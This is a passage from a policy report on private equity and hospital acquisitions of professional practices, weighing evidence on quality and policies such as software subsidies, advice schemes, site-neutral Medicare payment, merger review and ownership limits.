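Studies that find no change in quality vary in how much harm they can rule out. Arnold and colleagues' results are fairly precise. About 4% of colonoscopy patients had a complication, and the data would be hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 0.14 percentage points after private equity bought the practice. But complications and missed polyps are only part of quality, and the study didn't cover waiting times or how well doctors explained the results.

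*Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) compared 24,397 Medicare patients whose doctors' practices had a new private equity owner with about 122,000 similar patients. Emergency visits fell by 1.4%, or about eight a year for every 1,000 patients. There was no clear change in hospital stays that good primary care might have prevented, and the data are consistent with anything from a 4% fall to a 5% rise. The main analysis followed patients for only 18 months after the purchase, which may be too short for extra screening to prevent many illnesses.

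Some evidence from England suggests a benefit. Since 2015, some National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and community services, have taken over general practices. *Impact of vertical integration on patients’ use of hospital services in England* (Saunders, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared 39 of these practices with 492 that were not taken over. Emergency readmissions within 30 days fell by 5% and emergency admissions by 3%. For a practice with 10,000 patients, that is about nine fewer readmissions and 27 fewer emergency admissions a year.

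Visits to emergency departments and outpatient clinics also fell at first, by 2% and 1%, but those reductions disappeared within one or two years. The drop in readmissions showed no clear sign of fading, though it was only just statistically significant to begin with. Some of the practices might have closed if a trust hadn't taken them over, so comparing them with stable practices could understate the benefit to their patients.

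### How much is due to better technology?

Bargaining power probably explains the largest price increases, and owners' incentives probably explain most of the changes in treatment. The effect of technology is harder to assess because these studies didn't record what software a practice used before and after the sale. Lagging hospitals did get better electronic records after larger systems bought them, but we can't tell from that whether their patients became healthier.

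Technology could have contributed to a few of these results. Software that handles the paperwork might help explain the extra wellness visits in primary care. In Lite's study, patients of investor-owned dental practices returned about 15% sooner after a diagnostic visit than other patients. Either a better reminder system or a sales target could produce that result. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare acquired practices that got new software with acquired practices that kept their old systems.

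If the owner of an independent practice rented such software instead of selling the practice, patients might get the extra check-ups without the price increases that come from merging with a competitor. But they might not pay less. The large veterinary groups passed on little of their savings because clients had trouble comparing prices, and an independent owner whose clients have the same trouble could keep the savings from AI too.

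## Which policies would stop technology costs from deciding who stays independent?

Advice and shared vetting of tools are probably the best ways to help small firms keep up with AI, because an owner's time often costs more than the subscription. Governments have had trouble getting software subsidies to the firms that need them. Although equal Medicare payments and stricter merger review have little to do with technology, they could keep more practices independent, because payment rates and bargaining power seem to have led more practices to sell than software costs did.

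### Vouchers and grants for software

In 2022 Britain tried a software subsidy called Help to Grow: Digital, which paid up to half the cost of approved business software for a year, to a limit of £5,000. The government budgeted £296 million and hoped to reach 100,000 small and medium-sized firms by March 2025. RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) reports that 1,507 firms applied and 830 used a voucher before the scheme closed to applications in February 2023. Even if every voucher had been worth £5,000, the discounts would have totalled only about £4 million.

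Many owners had never heard of the scheme, and others found the choice of software too narrow. A lot of the firms that applied already knew what they wanted, although the government had hoped to reach owners who didn't. Three quarters of the firms in a follow-up survey said they wouldn't have bought the software without the voucher, but only 106 firms replied.

Even free software can go unused. *Hand-holding and the power of free* (Moody, 2023) describes a randomised trial that gave small businesses a year's free access to an online system for processing invoices. Some also got weekly email reminders to use it. Few businesses used the system much, and the reminders made no detectable difference. Innovation Growth Lab's *Lessons on designing tech RCTs with SMEs* reports on another trial, designed to help London shops and hospitality businesses adopt AI. Its target was 500 firms, but only 229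 were recruited and only 43 answered the final survey. Brexit and Covid-19 made recruitment harder, but it had been difficult from the start.

These results make sense if time is the main obstacle. In the earlier example of a $1,200 AI tool, a firm needed 2.7 professionals to break even, and halving the subscription price lowered that to 2.1. A voucher for half the price would have the same effect until it ran out.

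Singapore has had more success. Its Productivity Solutions Grant helps firms pay for technology from a government-approved list, which saves owners some of the work of choosing. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme* (2023) estimates that the grant raised firms' productivity by 3.0% and their revenue by 2.2%, with the largest improvements at smaller firms. However, the ministry was evaluating its own government's programme, and the data cover 2017 to 2020, before generative AI.

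The grant now covers more AI tools, under a plan in *Harness AI as a Strategic Advantage* (Singapore Ministry of Finance, 2026). Firms can also deduct four times what they spend on AI from their taxable income, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year for two years. At Singapore's 17% company tax rate, a firm that spends S$2,000 saves S$1,360 in tax, compared with S$340 from an ordinary deduction. The cap stops very large firms from getting much more than small ones. But a firm with no taxable profit gets nothing, because the government won't pay this benefit in cash. The government is also expanding its AI training, starting with accountants and lawyers.

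Grants also involve paperwork that doesn't shrink with the size of the firm. PwC's *Helping SMEs sustain, not just adopt, AI will be key for Singapore* describes a finance director who found the paperwork for a different grant tedious and said it added to the load on overworked staff. A large firm can give such forms to an administrator. Singapore is merging three of its grants into one scheme, which should make applying simpler, but Enterprise Singapore's *Building resilient businesses in the changing world* notes that larger companies will be eligible too.

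An AI grant may also do little for a practice that has barely digitised. The Economic Survey of Singapore (2026) finds that firms tend to adopt AI after adopting more basic digital tools. A dentist who still uses paper charts would need help with the basic tools first.

### Advice, vetted tools and shared buying

Under the HITECH Act, regional extension centres advised small practices on electronic records. Everson and colleagues suggest setting up new centres to narrow the gap between independent doctors and those in larger organisations. This approach could also work for AI, since advisers who have compared ten AI scribes for one practice can reuse the comparison for the next.

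This kind of help reduces the time owners spend on a tool, which vouchers don't cover. The owner in the earlier example spent 40 hours a year choosing, checking and maintaining one. If a professional body took over half of that work for all its members, the break-even size would fall from 2.7 professionals to 1.3, a bigger drop than halving the subscription price would achieve.

Small British firms have asked for something similar. In a consultation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, many said they had trouble judging which tools would suit them and didn't trust suppliers' advice. The OECD proposes local advice hubs as a first point of contact, followed by vouchers, with catalogues of accredited products. It also wants to promote new technology when a firm passes to a new owner. That would suit the professions because a retiring owner whose practice has up-to-date systems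 may find it easier to sell to a younger colleague instead of a chain.

Wakefield's *Guiding firms through the maze of technology adoption* describes a British accelerator programme in which three universities and a consultancy helped law and accountancy firms choose technology and get their staff to use it. The programme had £1.8 million in public funding and aimed to help about 60 law firms, according to Legal Futures' *£1.8m grant to help SME law firms “make sense” of tech market*. That is at most about £30,000 per law firm, because some of the money was spent on accountancy firms. The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England, has made supporting small firms' use of technology part of its strategy. Reaching most small firms would require something much cheaper than the accelerator, such as a public list of vetted tools.

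Such a list could be out of date within months because AI products change quickly. A professional body that accepts sponsorship from suppliers may not judge them fairly. It's also unclear how much difference the HITECH centres made, because the practices that used them were already keener on electronic records.

Practices can also buy technology together. If 50 two-person practices shared the hypothetical $60,000 system, the fixed cost would be $600 a head, the same as in a 100-person firm. They would have to agree on one system and who maintains it, which may be why more practices don't do this. US antitrust law generally lets competing practices buy software jointly, but it doesn't let them agree on what to charge insurers, so a cooperative can match a chain's costs without gaining its bargaining power.

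### Making data easier to share and move

A small practice can afford its software and still lose patients because it can't exchange records with the local hospital. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", or unreasonably interfering with the access to or exchange of electronic health information. Software suppliers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Since 2024, hospitals and doctors who block information can lose some of their Medicare income. In September 2025 the US health department said it would put more resources into enforcement.

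The ban could become more important as AI tools spread. If a records supplier refuses to connect another company's AI scribe to sell more of its own, that may count as information blocking, although the law makes exceptions for reasons such as privacy and security. Suppliers of certified records systems must also let a practice export all its patients' data, which makes it easier for the practice to leave.

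In *Should Government Subsidize Electronic Health Records?*, Marlow argues that suppliers have an incentive to discourage data sharing with competitors' systems. Marlow opposes subsidies but still sees a role for government, and suggests that the best it can do may be to set "rules of the road" and fund research.

The ban took effect in 2021, but a year later few primary care doctors found it very easy to use information from an organisation with a different records supplier. The ban is also hard to enforce against doctors and hospitals, because regulators have to show that a provider knew its conduct was unreasonable. Even a hospital that shares its data perfectly can tell its doctors to refer patients to one another.

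Some British law firms have paid fees to get their own data back from suppliers, and such fees could trap a solo lawyer with a bad product. From January 2027, the European Union's Data Act will stop cloud suppliers from charging customers to switch. US lawyers and accountants have no comparable federal protection. A similar rule elsewhere would probably help small firms most, since large ones can negotiate exit terms before they sign.

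### Lighter duties for small firms

Complying with a rule is often a fixed cost. A solo accountant needs nearly as long to write a security plan as a firm of 20 does, so regulators sometimes ask less of small firms. The federal security rule for health records lets practices consider their size and resources when deciding how to comply. Since 2022, Medicare's replacement for Meaningful Use has automatically excused practices with 15 or fewer clinicians from being scored on electronic records.

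Lighter rules for small practices could expose clients to data leaks and undetected errors, which do the same harm whatever the practice's size. Excusing practices from a technology requirement also gives them one less reason to keep up, which could leave them further behind.

Staff numbers are also becoming a worse guide to risk. With AI, a two-person tax firm might serve as many clients as a ten-person firm once did. The federal data security rule for tax preparers avoids this problem by basing exemptions on the number of clients. A firm with information on fewer than 5,000 people doesn't have to produce a written risk assessment or a breach response plan, but it still has to protect the data.

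Another way to reduce firms' work is to have suppliers do more of it. If the maker of an AI tool had to pass a security test before selling to professional firms, each customer could skip most of its own security check. Exempting firms from the check would save the owner the same hours, but nobody would have checked the tool. However, testing would raise suppliers' fixed costs, which might keep some of the cheaper ones out of the market.

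### Equal Medicare payments

Medicare pays more for many services when a hospital department provides them than when a doctor's office does, which gives hospitals a reason to buy practices. Site-neutral payment, which means paying the same in both places, would remove that reason. In 2015 Congress adopted it for most new hospital departments away from the main campus, but existing ones kept their higher rates.

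The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has been closing that loophole one service at a time. According to its *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), the changes applied to clinic visits from 2019 and to drug infusions and injections from 2026, and a July 2026 proposal would extend them to scans that don't use a contrast dye.

 The equal rate for drug administration is 40% of the normal hospital rate, according to HealthLeaders.

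CMS issued its final outpatient payment rule for 2027 in early November 2026. Halleman (2026), in *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027*, reports that the rule makes more payments equal across sites of care, over hospitals' objections. Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, describes the contested changes as "moderated, but largely intact".

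Equal payment can remove most of the incentive to sell that a covered service creates. In the earlier example, Medicare paid $750 for a heart test in a hospital department and $260 in an office. The department would get $300 at 40% of the hospital rate. A cardiologist who does 100 tests a year would then bring in $4,000 more by moving them to the hospital, instead of $49,000.

However, the policy has covered only a small part of hospitals' income. CMS estimated that its proposal on scans would save Medicare and its members about $330 million in the first year, or roughly $94,000 on average for each of the 3,500 hospitals the rule affects. Departments on a hospital's main campus keep the higher rates, so a hospital could move a service there. Private insurers set their own payments and may keep paying hospitals more.

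Equal payment for clinic visits, which applied only to some services in some buildings, didn't stop the trend either. The share of doctors in doctor-owned practices was still falling between 2022 and 2024, several years after the change, though it might have fallen further without the policy.

The same rule would reduce a second advantage for hospitals. A federal programme called 340B lets some hospitals buy drugs at a large discount, while Medicare has paid them the standard price. Independent doctors don't get the discount, so a hospital can make more from the same drug. In July CMS proposed lowering these payments by $5.7 billion a year, including patients' share. By law, it would have to return that money through higher rates for hospitals' other services. Those higher rates could widen the payment gap between hospitals and doctors' offices wherever payments aren't yet equal.

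Hospitals argue that their outpatients tend to be sicker and that the cuts will hurt rural and poor areas. Ashley Thompson of the American Hospital Association made this case against the 2026 rule in Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS’ outpatient rule ‘exacerbating’ hospitals’ financial challenges*. CMS has exempted rural hospitals that are the only hospital in their area. If other hospitals need help keeping an emergency department open, Medicare could pay for that directly instead of paying extra for every scan.

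### Small purchases that add up

Companies usually have to notify US regulators of a merger only if it is worth more than about $130 million. An investor who buys 30 practices for $3 million each may never have to report a deal.

Each purchase can also look harmless on its own. Suppose a city has 50 practices with 2% of the market each, and an investor buys them one by one. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume a deal is harmful if it gives a firm more than 30% of the market and raises the HHI, a measure of concentration, by more than 100 points. No purchase meets that test until the 16th, when the investor already has 30% of the market. The guidelines therefore let regulators examine a series of purchases as a whole.

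The main test of this approach is the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 lawsuit against U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP). The FTC alleges that USAP spent a decade buying nearly every large anaesthesia practice in Texas and that this cost Texans tens of millions of dollars a year. USAP denied this. In February 2026 it asked the court to end the case, arguing that the FTC lacked "real-world evidence" of a monopoly, according to MLex's *US Anesthesia Partners seeks summary judgment against FTC in monopoly case* (2026). The FTC replied by citing an email in which an executive allegedly greeted price rises with "Cha-ching!", according to Becker's ASC Review's *FTC*.

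The FTC and U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP) reached a preliminary settlement in April 2026. Their *Joint Motion to Stay Litigation* (2026) asked for 180 days to carry it out, and the court paused the case until 18 November. The FTC kept the terms confidential when it announced the deal but promised that they would restore competition. If USAP can't carry them out, the FTC can go back to court.

USAP's private equity backer, Welsh Carson, had settled separately. It must limit its involvement in USAP and tell the FTC about certain future investments in anaesthesia and other hospital-based practices. The order lasts ten years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC reaches tentative deal in anesthesiology 'roll-up scheme' litigation*. However, it does not apply to other buyers.

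The FTC responds much faster to large deals. When the hospital system Ascension agreed to buy the surgery centre company AmSurg, the FTC made it sell several centres first, because the two companies competed in five metropolitan areas. Cooley's *FTC, Requiring Divestitures, Approves Final Consent Decree in Ascension/AmSurg Deal* (2026) reports that the FTC announced these terms in June 2026 and had given final approval by the end of August. In Texas, by contrast, patients and insurers had been paying the higher prices for years before the FTC sued.

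Earlier notice of deals would help because it lets officials see a roll-up while it is still small, though it doesn't block them. Since January 2026, California has required private equity groups and management companies to tell a state agency about many health care deals in advance.

Merger review targets bargaining power, so it can allow a chain to buy one practice in each of 50 towns and give them all better software. The best objection to merger review is that if an owner is retiring and the only buyer is the largest local group, the practice may close when regulators block the sale, and its patients may end up at that group anyway.

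### Who may own a practice

States could also restrict buyers directly. Most already require doctors to own medical practices, but investors get around this rule by using management companies. An Oregon law passed in June 2025 bars a management company from owning most of a medical practice it manages or controlling decisions such as hiring doctors and setting prices. Existing companies have until January 2029 to comply. The law exempts hospitals, although far more doctors work in hospital-owned practices than in practices owned by private equity.

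California took a narrower approach in October 2025. Its law bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with the professional judgement of doctors and dentists, including over billing codes and the choice of equipment. An investor might break this law by using X-ray software to set treatment targets, or by requiring clinicians to use an AI scribe that raises billing levels.

Older laws suggest that such restrictions can work. In Lammers's study, hospitals subject to a ban on employing doctors were much less likely to employ them, but they were also less likely to have electronic records. Keeping organisations apart may therefore slow the spread of technology.

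Some places have instead loosened the rules on who can own a law firm. England and Wales have let non-lawyers own law firms for over a decade, under a 2007 act, and Arizona dropped its ban in 2021. The AI-based firm Lawhive has used both systems to raise outside money and open its own firms. Outside investment could help a small firm pay for technology without selling to a larger one. But the looser rules also let very large companies enter the market, such as the accounting firm KPMG, which won an Arizona licence in 2025.

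Changes in ownership rules can take more than a decade to have their main effect, so a lack of consolidation in the early years doesn't show that small firms are safe. Non-vets have been able to own veterinary practices in Britain since 1999, but most of the large groups' growth came after 2013.

### The case for doing nothing

Many small firms are adopting AI without help. Most solo lawyers in Clio's survey already used it, and doctors can get a basic scribe for free. A subsidy would mostly pay firms like these for what they were going to do anyway, just as HITECH mostly paid hospitals that would have adopted electronic records without it.

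Waiting also has benefits when a technology is changing quickly. Marlow argues that it would have been better to delay investment in electronic records until the technology could share data. A list of approved AI tools could likewise lead small firms to invest too early if it steered them towards products about to become obsolete.

Limits on ownership could also do more harm than good. An owner near retirement may have no successor, and an outside investor may be the only buyer willing to pay for new systems. If the law forbids selling to that investor, the practice might close instead of staying independent.

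These arguments are strong against subsidising subscriptions, which are already cheap. They are weaker against advice, because the surveys count a lawyer who uses a chatbot for letters as an adopter, and connecting AI to client records takes much more work. They don't apply well to Medicare, because the government already sets the prices that favour hospitals, so leaving those prices unchanged is also a policy. Waiting is risky with roll-ups, because blocking a purchase is much easier than breaking up a merged group.

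| Policy | Cause it treats | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers and grants | Price of software | Don't pay for the owner's time |
| Advice, vetted tools and shared buying | Fixed cost of choosing and checking tools | Lists go out of date quickly |
| Data-sharing and portability rules | Patients lost to incompatible software, and fees for leaving a supplier | Don't make hospitals refer patients to independents |
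| Duties scaled to size | Fixed cost of compliance | Clients may be less protected |
| Equal Medicare payments | Higher payments to hospitals | Cover only some services and don't bind private insurers |
| Review of serial purchases | Bargaining power from buying competitors | Often comes years too late |
| Limits on ownership and control | Takeovers by investors | Can block useful investment, and may exempt hospitals |
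| Opening ownership to outsiders | Small firms' lack of capital | Lets in large buyers as well |
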